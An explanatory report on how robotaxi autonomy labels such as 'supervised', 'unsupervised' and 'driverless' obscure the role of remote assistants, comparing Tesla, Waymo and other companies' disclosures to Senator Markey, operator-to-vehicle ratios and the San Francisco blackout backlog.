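# Ambiguous autonomy labels and the disclosure of human oversight

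## The human roles behind an autonomous machine

An autonomy label is a word or name that a company uses to tell the public how far a machine works without people. Robotaxis, delivery robots and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) carry such labels, most commonly "supervised", "unsupervised", "driverless" and "remotely monitored". Many of these products still have people who watch, answer questions, give permission or take over. A customer can rarely tell from the label how many of these people there are, what they can do or how often they do it.

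Robotaxis, which carry passengers while software drives, have the fullest public record of this work. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff, and their replies form part of that record. Interiano (2026) replied for the truck developer Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and executives of May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent their own letters.

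### One trip and a blocked street

A robotaxi may turn a corner and find road works that are missing from its map, with cones blocking the only lane. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it, can perform the whole driving task under defined conditions. What happens when it meets the cones depends on which people the company has assigned to support the car.

A safety monitor may be on board, an employee who watches the car and can stop it or take over. This is supervision, which means that a person watches continuously and must step in when needed. A safety monitor can see the cones through the windscreen and can act without a request from the car.

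If nobody from the company is on board, the car typically slows or stops and sends a request to an operations centre. A remote assistant there looks at the camera images and gives the car information or advice, but does not steer, brake or accelerate. SAE International, the engineering body that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, describes almost exactly this case in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021): the assistant provides a path around the construction and the car follows it by itself. In another of its examples, a car has stopped for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, compared the arrangement to phoning a friend.

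Sometimes the assistant only has to approve the car's plan. Motional described a car that stops and sends its operations centre an account of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant accepts the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a jammed pickup zone.

A remote driver does more, performing some or all of the driving in real time from another location. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* has since followed SAE's distinction between assisting and driving, dropping the looser term "remote operator". If remote help fails, someone has to go to the car. Motional may send field staff, and Waymo promised riders on an older help page that a roadside team would arrive within minutes and drive them to their destination.

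A reviewer may go through the recording after the trip. Aurora records every assistance session and links it to the specialist's user account, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week. A review can lead to new software or employee retraining, but it cannot change the trip being reviewed. It is therefore not an intervention, defined here as any human input during operation that changes, approves or replaces what the machine would have done.

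Most of this looks the same to a passenger, who sees the car pause and then move. Someone abroad may have suggested a path, or someone nearby may have steered. There may also have been no human involvement, since Waymo told Markey in a letter that its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before a person answers.

### Five questions inside one word

A label such as "driverless" merges five facts about the people involved: who initiates contact, what the person may do, whether the machine can reject the person's input, how fast the person must act, and how many machines the person covers. Two companies can use the same label and differ on most of these facts.

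A supervisor notices trouble and acts, whereas a remote assistant in most robotaxi fleets waits for a request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) insists that its assistants do not continuously watch a car or a set of cars, and that they respond to requests from the driving software. At Tesla, a rider can also call for help, and the operators watch a queue of requests rather than the cars. Who can start the contact matters most when the software fails to detect a mistake. If only the car can, a person learns of the mistake late or never, unless a rider or a bystander reports it.

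The verb "monitor" makes the human role unclear. On its older help page, Waymo said it monitors all of its active cars. Zoox wrote to Markey that its remote team monitors the fleet, and in the same paragraph that its staff are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. These statements are compatible if monitoring means checking vehicle positions and fault alerts on a screen without watching the road, but a rider could hardly guess that.

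Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do, from answering simple questions to steering the car. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, which Waymo's assistants do. Staff at Aurora and May Mobility can give advice and approvals but cannot steer or brake. Tesla's operators may move a car a short distance forward or back, and once every other option has failed, they may drive it directly at up to 10 mph. Tesla calls these employees remote assistance operators, but in SAE's terminology a person who steers in real time is a remote driver. Waymo has a borderline tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

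All seven companies told Markey that the car can reject bad advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Robotics researchers call this "intelligent disobedience". *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) illustrates it with a guide dog that refuses to cross when a car is coming, even if its handler commands it to.

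The safeguard has failed in at least one case. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, recounts that federal accident investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The guide dog comparison suggests why this can happen. The dog refuses a command because it perceives traffic that its handler does not, and a robotaxi is in the same position when someone proposes a path with a cyclist in it. But when the software requests help because it cannot interpret a scene, it has much less to check the answer against, so the power to refuse probably protects less well against a wrong interpretation than against a blocked path.

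How fast the person must act depends on the role. A supervising driver has to respond at once. A remote driver needs a nearly live picture, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. Waymo gives its median one-way transmission time as about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. The assistant also has to look at the scene and reply, which brings the total to what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds".

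The companies argue that no one's safety depends on those seconds, because a car that gets no answer either carries on safely or stops. An Aurora truck, for instance, would pull off the freeway if nobody responded. This argument is stronger for the people in the vehicle than for the people around it, whom a stopped car can still endanger. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, until a police officer got in and drove it out of the way.

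In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. This is possible because most exchanges last seconds and assistants then return to a common pool instead of being assigned particular cars. They could not watch that many cars continuously. The pool is also vulnerable when many cars need help at once, which the average number of cars per assistant does not show. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, and a backlog of their requests for confirmation delayed some responses, according to a company statement that Stanford CIS (the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School) reproduced.

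### What the SAE levels cover

Engineers and regulators usually describe driving automation using SAE Levels 0 to 5. Most of the argument about robotaxis concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, while a human driver supervises it throughout, watching the road and responding to whatever it misses. According to SAE's plain-language chart, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a person using these features is driving even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as slow freeway traffic. The person need not watch the road but must take over when the system issues a request. At Level 4 the system also brings the car to a stable stop without help if a part breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, and everyone inside is a passenger.

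The levels divide the driving task between a person and a system. They don't cover staffing or how often anyone gives help. A car that receives advice once a month and a car that receives it every mile are both at Level 4, provided the software does all of the driving.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's automation level based on what it intends the feature to do, not on measurements, and SAE International concedes that no practical set of tests could verify the choice. A prototype with an employee in the driver's seat supervising the entire trip still counts as Level 4 if that is the design intent for the finished product, so the label does not show whether a human is supervising the car.

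Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a Waymo car could be said to revert to Level 2 for the tens of seconds in which it seeks help, and that remote assistants are in effect drivers. SAE's text gives him some support. It counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and its definition of a driver includes anyone who performs any part of that task in real time. The assistant who identifies an empty bag is classifying an object. SAE nonetheless treats this as assistance, because it holds that the software performs the complete task even while a person helps. The disagreement comes down to whether the car checks the person's answer against its own sensors before it acts. An answer that it checks is one more input, but if it acts without checking, as the school bus case suggests can happen, the person has done a small part of the driving.

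Scales of this kind go back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 set out ten levels of automation for undersea robots, from a human doing everything to a machine completing the task alone. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, follow the development of these scales through SAE's levels to a five-level scale that ranks software agents by the user's remaining role.

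### Four labels against the five questions

SAE dropped several popular words because of confusions like these. It rejects "unmanned" because the word doesn't distinguish a car operated by a remote driver from one operated by software. It also avoids "autonomous", and would call a system that depends on outside parties for important functions "cooperative". It warns against using "control" without qualification. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Waymo and Zoox all use that word in their letters to explain that the software keeps control.

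"Supervised" is the most informative of the four labels in common use, at least in SAE's sense, where supervising means watching and responding. Monitoring means only watching, so "remotely monitored" implies less oversight than it seems to. "Unsupervised" means that nobody who must step in is watching continuously, but the vehicle may still get any amount of help on request. "Driverless" means little more than that nobody is driving from the driver's seat. SAE's own examples include a vehicle in "driverless operation" with a remote person standing by to drive it.

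Each label in the table has its ordinary or SAE meaning. A company may mean something narrower, but a customer couldn't tell that from the label alone.

| Label | Who starts the contact? | What may the person do? | Can the machine refuse? | How fast must the person act? | How many machines per person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | The person, by watching | Take over the driving | No | At once | Unanswered, unless the supervisor is on board (then one) |
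| Unsupervised | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Driverless | Unanswered | Not drive from the driver's seat; remote driving unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Remotely monitored | Unanswered; the wording suggests the person | Watch; anything further unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |

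## What "supervised", "unsupervised" and "remotely monitored" cover in robotaxis

Tesla sells one product as "supervised" and runs another as "unsupervised". Its investor updates and its letter to Senator Markey describe many of the people involved in both, so a reader can work out much of the human involvement that the label "unsupervised" omits.

### Tesla's route from "supervised" to "unsupervised"

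Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driving software that Tesla sells to owners of its cars. The owner sits at the wheel, watches the road and remains the driver. Tesla tells investors in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the software needs active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". "Supervised" is accurate, though it is an odd addition to "Full Self-Driving". Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany had called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the US.

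Tesla's Robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, according to InsideEVs. Electrek's *Tesla is trying to deceive investors* adds that the monitor could reach a kill switch. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee sat behind the wheel, and still did in July 2026. Tesla lists the Bay Area under "Safety Driver" and notes that the cars there use FSD (Supervised), yet it counts the area among the seven where Robotaxi is "live", so the name "Robotaxi" doesn't rule out a human driver.

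In October 2025 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the Austin fleet had covered more than 250,000 miles without anyone in the driver's seat, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Every car still had a monitor in it. The summary in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) calls these miles "unsupervised", in the same entry that describes the Austin fleet as supervised. Anyone who trusts that wording will compare them with the 380,000 unsupervised miles Tesla reported in July 2026, which are a different measure, and wrongly conclude that a growing fleet had added only 130,000 miles in nine months.

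Tesla has used "unsupervised" in its current sense since 22 January 2026, when it announced the first public rides in Austin without a monitor in the car. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that Elluswamy said "a few" vehicles would be unsupervised and that the proportion without safety monitors would grow. He treated "unsupervised" and "without safety monitors" as equivalent, so a working definition of an unsupervised Tesla robotaxi is one with no employee inside.

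An employee could still be following close behind. A rider's video from the first days showed what looked like a Tesla chase car, and The Drive (2026) concluded that the monitors had moved into the following cars. If those employees watched the taxi continuously and could stop it, they were supervising it in SAE's sense from another vehicle. The video can't show whether they could stop the taxi, and it covers only the launch. Outsiders were still unsure seven months later, when Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that it "looks like" the Austin fleet was operating fully autonomously.

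In its letter to Senator Markey of 26 March 2026, Tesla wrote that it had run a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. For the first seven months, its public rides had a monitor on board. "Fully autonomous" makes sense here only as a description of what Tesla designed the software to do, just as a Level 4 prototype counts as Level 4 even with an employee at the wheel. A senator asking about human oversight could easily read it as a statement about staffing.

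Tesla expanded unsupervised rides to Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Its July table of cities lists all five, and Austin, as "Ramping Unsupervised". That label could apply to a city where one car in fifty runs without a monitor or one where nearly all do.

The mileage rose quickly:

- On 22 July 2026 Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as reported by Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.
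- On 3 September it announced more than one million. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, explains these as miles without a safety monitor in the vehicle.
- By the end of September the total was close to 3.2 million kilometres, or about two million miles, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, who describes them as driverless.

On James's reading, a mile with a chase car behind the taxi would count as unsupervised. So would a stretch that a remote employee drove, unless Tesla subtracts it. The term also affects Tesla's running total of deliveries, which includes any "unsupervised Robotaxis" that the company puts into commercial operation. Tesla defines that total in line with chief executive Elon Musk's 2025 performance award.

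Owners of ordinary Teslas do not have an unsupervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, Tesla aimed to release one in the second quarter of 2027, for use only in the zones where its robotaxis run. In November, Tesla put its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, on sale to the public, with first deliveries planned for December. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reports that buyers must also pay $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription". Buyers cannot tell from this label whether remote staff will support the car.

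### What Tesla's remote staff may do

When a Tesla robotaxi has no monitor in the car, staff can still intervene from two remote centres, in Austin and Palo Alto. The March letter is the fullest account of their powers. They can advise the car, nudge it, and change its path or destination. They can also talk to riders over an audio link, lock and unlock the doors, and reboot systems.

Direct driving is a last resort, limited to 10 mph and meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. An employee can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla describes a stricter condition, that direct input starts only from a standstill. It also says the system checks the connection quality and the car's health before accepting commands.

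Tesla says its remote employees rarely drive its robotaxis. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found that by October 2026 five of Tesla's crash reports to the federal road safety regulator described a remote employee driving.

Tesla's account supports the word "unsupervised" in the sense that no one watches a car remotely all the time. Its remote operators watch a queue of requests and can't connect to a car until internal software assigns them to it. But in the letter Tesla answers questions only about remote assistance, and it does not mention cars that follow its robotaxis.

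For a Tesla robotaxi, then, "unsupervised" means that no one in the car has the job of watching it. There can still be a person in the car behind, and a remote employee can still change the route or drive the robotaxi at 10 mph.

### A Waymo request, step by step

Waymo prefers "fully autonomous" to "unsupervised" and says it has never used remote driving. The exchange it described to Markey on 17 February 2026 goes roughly as follows.

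1. The car's software meets an ambiguous scene and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed, because Waymo treats a second opinion as useful redundancy.
2. A dispatch system matches the request with a free assistant who holds the certificate for that type of question. Checking whether a passenger has left something behind and proposing a path around an obstacle need different training.
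3. The car keeps driving, or keeps waiting, and goes on working at the problem. Usually it finds the answer before the assistant does.
4. If it has not, the assistant looks at the scene and sends a piece of information or a suggested path.
5. The software compares the suggestion with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to the pool.

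Collisions, police and tow trucks go to a more senior group, the Event Response Team, which works only in the United States.

In *Advice, not control*, Waymo describes its connection as fast as the blink of an eye. That fits the median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds in the US and 250 milliseconds abroad, but a full answer takes seconds. Markey had asked for the worst case as well as the average. Waymo gave him medians, which don't show how long the slowest messages take.

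For remote driving, video must travel from the car to the driver and commands must travel back. Doubling Waymo's figures to cover both trips gives roughly 300 milliseconds for a US centre and 500 for one abroad, before the driver reacts. If the 300-millisecond danger threshold that Markey's office cites refers to the round trip, Waymo's connection would be marginal at best for driving. That is consistent with the company's argument that remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote advice. Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay, because the network route affects delay more than distance does.

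In Waymo's letter, the 2 mph tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road fits awkwardly with the statement just before it that nobody is "able to start driving an AV remotely". At that speed the car covers less than half a metre in half a second, so delay is a small problem. It is harder to settle who is driving, because Waymo does not explain whether the employee or the software picks the fixed steering angle, or whether the software can halt the movement. If the employee picks both the angle and the moment to move, the tool is more like Tesla's nudge than like advice. As of February Waymo had used the tool only in training, so this concerns what the company permits, not what passengers have experienced. Waymo's public post from the same month doesn't mention the tool.

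### Seven companies' permissions compared

The other five companies describe narrower roles. The table gives each company's position on the date of its letter to Markey.

| Company and date (2026) | What remote staff may tell the car | May they move the car directly? | Delay reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 17 February | Information and advice, after the truck sends a request | No; the design does not allow it | None |
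| May Mobility, 3 March | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the car proposes | No; they have no access to the controls | 100–140 ms from car to centre |
| Motional, 3 March | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the car to move or stop | No; the software cannot hand over driving | None |
| Nuro, 3 March | "Limited, structured input" | They "do not directly drive" | "A few hundred milliseconds" in total |
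| Tesla, 26 March | Advice, a new path, a new destination | Yes: short nudges, and driving at up to 10 mph as a last resort | None |
| Waymo, 17 February | Answers to questions, suggested paths | Not by steering, but one tool prompts a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | Median 150 ms (US) and 250 ms (abroad), one way |
| Zoox, 3 March | An assessment of the scene, a suggested path | No | None |

Delay matters most at Tesla, which gave no figure for it. In its letter, Tesla skipped Markey's question about delay, which came between his questions about overseas staff and driving licences. If the loop takes 300 milliseconds, a car going 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres before the remote driver's command arrives. Tesla's check on connection quality presumably sets some limit on delay, but the company has not told Markey what it is. Interiano, Motional and Zoox also left out figures, but their omission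 is easier to justify because their staff only advise.

In their letters, Aurora, May Mobility and Motional say that remote driving is technically impossible in their vehicles. Nuro writes that its assistants do not drive the vehicles remotely, which could be true even if its system allowed it.

Nuro also refers to "remote assistants who supervise vehicles", although it says in the same letter that they help when a car meets something uncertain, which is not supervision in SAE's sense. The work is much the same at Zoox and Waymo, but Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet and Waymo says its staff do not. By the companies' own accounts, "remotely monitored" would therefore be accurate for Zoox and false for Waymo, although there is little difference in what a passenger gets.

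### When advice decides the manoeuvre

Waymo's case for "advice, not control" rests on the car's ability to reject an assistant's guidance, which is a useful safeguard. Zoox points out that the car will not act on guidance that conflicts with what is in front of it, even if the assistant is looking at an out-of-date picture. Waymo adds that it does not design requests to help with avoiding collisions in real time, so the car brakes for a child in the road without waiting for an assistant.

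However, a person may still make the decision even when the car's own checks can block a move. The useful test is what the car would have done without the person's answer. Suppose a car is waiting behind cones and will cross into the next lane only if a human assistant approves and its own check finds the path clear. Either condition can keep the car where it is, but if the path was clear all along, the car moved because the assistant approved.

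By that test, people decide nothing in most of Waymo's requests, because the software resolves them first. They also decide little when the car was about to proceed anyway and the assistant agrees. May Mobility's assistants, by contrast, approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so they are giving permission rather than just advice.

Waymo's example of a car waiting for a cyclist falls in between. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, and a human assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, which it does. The assistant chose where the car should go next, but the software controlled when the car moved and kept the cyclist safe.

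An assistant's answer to a question can also determine a manoeuvre. In the known example, a car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. Checking for obstacles offers little protection against this kind of error, because the road beside a stopped school bus may be clear but still illegal to use.

Waymo has some independent support from a 2025 audit of its remote assistance by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which visited a centre for several days and examined whether the work counted as assistance or remote driving. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. This is good evidence that Waymo's staff were not steering cars. The audit can't show who chose the manoeuvre, because the best practice counts a suggestion as assistance as long as the software determines how to carry it out safely. The best practice comes from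 an industry consortium, and Aurora says it "led the charge" in writing the definitions.

"Advice, not control" fairly describes who operates the steering and brakes at Waymo, leaving aside the 2 mph tool, but it poorly describes the requests in which a car waits for permission or relies on a person's reading of the scene. No one outside the companies knows how common those requests are. Markey asked all seven companies what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, and none gave him a figure.

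## Operators per machine: how the ratio is calculated and what it hides

Waymo would not tell Markey how often its remote staff help, but it did publish how many there are. Its February 2026 figures were about 70 assistants on duty and 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. Waymo also said the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides each week.

An operator-to-machine ratio compares the people on duty with the machines operating at the same time. The 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, including any that are charging, parked or under repair, so this isn't strictly an operator-to-machine ratio.

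### What goes into 1 to 43

Waymo does not publish how many cars it has in service at once, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. At an assumed average of 15 mph, including stops at lights, its cars would take about 267,000 hours to drive four million miles a week. Spread over the week's 168 hours, that is about 1,590 cars driving at any moment, or one assistant for every 23 cars. The ratio would be 1 to 17 at an average of 20 mph and 1 to 28 at 12 mph.

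The number of people is just as ambiguous. Waymo's 70 include the Event Response Team, and not every assistant is certified for every type of request, so fewer than 70 people may be available to a car stuck behind cones. On the other hand, Waymo's letter to Markey describes the assistants as a "relatively small portion" of the staff who support the fleet, who also include mechanics, electricians, security guards and others. It makes sense to leave out mechanics, who don't help a car in the middle of a trip, but there is less reason to leave out the roadside workers who fetch stalled cars.

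The number of operators on duty also differs from the number employed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo "currently employs 70 remote operators", but keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take 11,760 hours of work a week. That is 294 employees at 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and training.

The table shows how much the ratio changes with these choices. The first row uses only Waymo's figures, and each of the others adds the assumption in brackets.

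| What is counted | People | Cars | Cars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty, whole fleet | 70 | 3,000 | 43 |
| Assistants on duty, cars on the move (at 15 mph) | 70 | 1,590 | 23 |
| Assistants employed, whole fleet (40-hour weeks) | 294 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Everyone on duty who helps cars during trips, whole fleet (if assistants are a quarter of them) | 280 | 3,000 | 11 |
| The same people, cars on the move | 280 | 1,590 | 6 |

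Waymo's letter lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among its trade secrets, although it gives both numbers needed to calculate the ratio of 1 to 43. Two weeks later, the company also declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to fleet size, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Presumably Waymo is protecting more detailed figures, such as the ratio by hour, city or type of request, which would show whether enough operators are available when cars need them.

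The February figure is also out of date. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October and cites a Semafor report for the plan in its title. With 70 assistants, 4,000 cars would make the ratio 1 to 57. Keeping it at 1 to 43 with 20,000 cars would take about 467 assistants on duty. Waymo doesn't expect to hire in proportion because, it says, its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. A rise in cars per assistant could therefore come from better software, fewer assistants per request, or both.

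### The same staff, very different amounts of help

The website Human Progress reprints an argument from a newsletter, *The AV Market Strategist*, that having 70 people cover 3,000 cars proves the software handles the vast majority of driving by itself. The argument is right that people aren't driving the whole fleet remotely. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most 70 cars can be getting help at any moment, which is about 4% of the 1,590 on the move.

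Staffing levels alone don't show how often a car gets help. An assistant can spend an hour on one long problem, on a hundred short ones, or mostly waiting. Calculating an intervention rate from staffing also requires knowing how busy the assistants are and how long a session lasts. Waymo has published neither number, beyond telling Markey that an interaction typically lasts "only seconds".

The following cases are illustrations, not estimates. All of them fit Waymo's published staffing, mileage and rides.

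| Share of time assistants are busy | Length of a session | Sessions a week | Miles per session | Sessions per 100 rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 30 seconds | 705,600 | 6 | 176 |
| Half | 2 minutes | 176,400 | 23 | 44 |
| A tenth | 30 seconds | 141,120 | 28 | 35 |
| A tenth | 5 minutes | 14,112 | 283 | 4 |

In the second row, half of 11,760 hours is 5,880 hours, or 352,800 minutes, which is enough for 176,400 two-minute sessions. Over four million miles, that is one session every 23 miles. In the last row, a tenth of the hours is 70,560 minutes, which is enough for 14,112 five-minute sessions, or one every 283 miles.

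The same 70 people could be helping nearly twice per ride or once in 28 rides, a range of about fifty to one that a reader who knows only "1 to 43" can't narrow. Waymo's "only seconds" makes the 30-second rows more plausible than the five-minute one, but it doesn't settle the rate, because the assistants' idle time is unknown.

Estimating how many rides include a remote session from a rate per mile requires excluding the miles driven without passengers. Waymo's totals come to ten miles per ride, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of the miles the company now drives in California carry no passenger. If that held for the whole fleet, and help came evenly over all miles, close to half of the sessions would happen in empty cars. A rate of one session per 23 miles would then mean that roughly one ride in four or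 five includes a session with the passenger on board.

### How many machines can one person handle?

Robotics researchers had a formula for this well before robotaxis carried the public. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed it in the early 2000s and called the result "fan-out". It uses neglect time, which is how long a machine keeps working acceptably with no attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again.

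Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each robot works by itself for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, an operator who has just helped one robot has time to help five others before the first needs help again. The operator can run six in all.

Under this formula, continuous supervision is expensive because a machine that someone must always watch has a neglect time of zero and a fan-out of one. A company can assign each person more than one machine only if the machines can be left alone some of the time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes Waymo's 70 assistants as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", which cannot mean that they watch all of them continuously.

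In the second row of the illustrations, a car that averages 15 mph and gets a session every 23 miles needs help about once every 91 minutes. The session itself takes two of those minutes, so the neglect time is 89 minutes and the fan-out is about 45. On the same assumptions, each assistant has 23 moving cars, about half the maximum fan-out, so the assistants are busy about half the time.

Fan-out is the maximum number of machines one person could handle if the machines needed help one at a time, the person never rested, and switching between machines took no time. If the operator in our robot example needs an extra 30 seconds to understand each new situation, the interaction time rises to two and a half minutes and the fan-out falls from six to five.

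Staffing planners usually start from the other end, with the average load:

Average load = requests per hour × session length in hours

The result is the average number of people busy at once. The second row's 176,400 sessions a week are 1,050 an hour, and at two minutes each they keep 35 people busy. The last row's 84 sessions an hour, at five minutes each, keep seven people busy. Both averages look comfortable with 70 people on duty.

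Some slack is necessary because requests don't arrive evenly. The engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the resulting waits for telephone exchanges a century ago, and his mathematics applies here too. Suppose requests arrive at random, independently of each other, and take two minutes on average. If an assistant works alone and is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 18 minutes. In a pool of 70 assistants who are equally busy, it is about five seconds, because someone is nearly always about to finish. This strongly favors Waymo's shared pool over a system that assigns each assistant a fixed set of cars.

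This depends, however, on cars needing help independently of one another. Oddly placed cones in front of one car in Phoenix don't make another car in Los Angeles more likely to meet a double-parked truck, but a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help with the same problem at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and left Waymo with a backlog of requests. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but at the time they sometimes requested confirmation from a person before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was young, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had kept the rule as its fleet grew.

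Waymo was slow to release numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that it remained "tight-lipped" at a regulators' conference on 9 January, and The Voice of San Francisco recounts that a judge reprimanded it for treating the number of stoppages as a trade secret. Waymo then disclosed three figures, which the city's transport agency repeated and built on in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

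- Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area.
- They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times.
- In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it.

KQED and SFCTA both turned the second figure into more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it counts stops. The cars averaged almost two each.

The 96% is only partly reassuring because it counts a car that waited three minutes the same as one that waited forty. SFMTA could not separate them because Waymo had claimed confidentiality over the details. The figure also doesn't show how many cars got moving because a person helped. Waymo argued in its filing that nobody can be certain an assistant's help was necessary without expert review of each stop. The remaining 4% is about 64 stops, which fits the 62 manual retrievals that a Waymo spokesperson later confirmed to KQED.

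City staff also had to wait for Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, and took up a third of the total. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on a normal day. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline too.

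A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car held up a city transit vehicle for 41. Firefighters on their way to a fire in Chinatown found a Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue, and the dispatcher who called for its removal was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first asked companies to avoid the area. SFMTA concedes it is hard to separate the effect of the stopped cars from that of the power cut. It also thinks its records undercount the problem, since staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city found at least four incidents in which first responders moved self-driving cars.

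Weekly averages would barely have shown any of this. In the earlier illustration, 70 assistants are busy half the time with two-minute sessions. Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every crossing had needed a two-minute confirmation and that all of them fell within four hours. The extra 233 hours of work would raise the assistants' workload for the whole week from 50% to 52%. During those four hours, however, 2,800 requests an hour would reach a pool that can answer 2,100. After half an hour, 350 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait ten minutes.

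A queue like this eventually limits itself because stationary cars send no new requests, but by then those cars are part of the traffic jam. Since the same pool of operators serves every city, a routine request from a car in Phoenix may have to wait behind requests from San Francisco.

The real numbers were surely different, since the cars asked for confirmation only at some crossings. But the sequence matches what Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, described at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. The cars handled the intersections early on, but requests increased towards the evening, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., yet the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. After the suspension, the cars still had to return through the same dark intersections.

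A company can respond to a surge in requests by reducing their number, adding staff or withdrawing cars. Waymo has mostly worked on reducing requests, with a software update that tells its cars about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. The update addresses the known cause, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure would raise different questions. Jain also told the hearing that Waymo can add assistants as demand rises, but his colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many staff had been hired for surges. Zoox also committed, in its letter to Markey, to tracking how busy its remote staff are in real time and reducing the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

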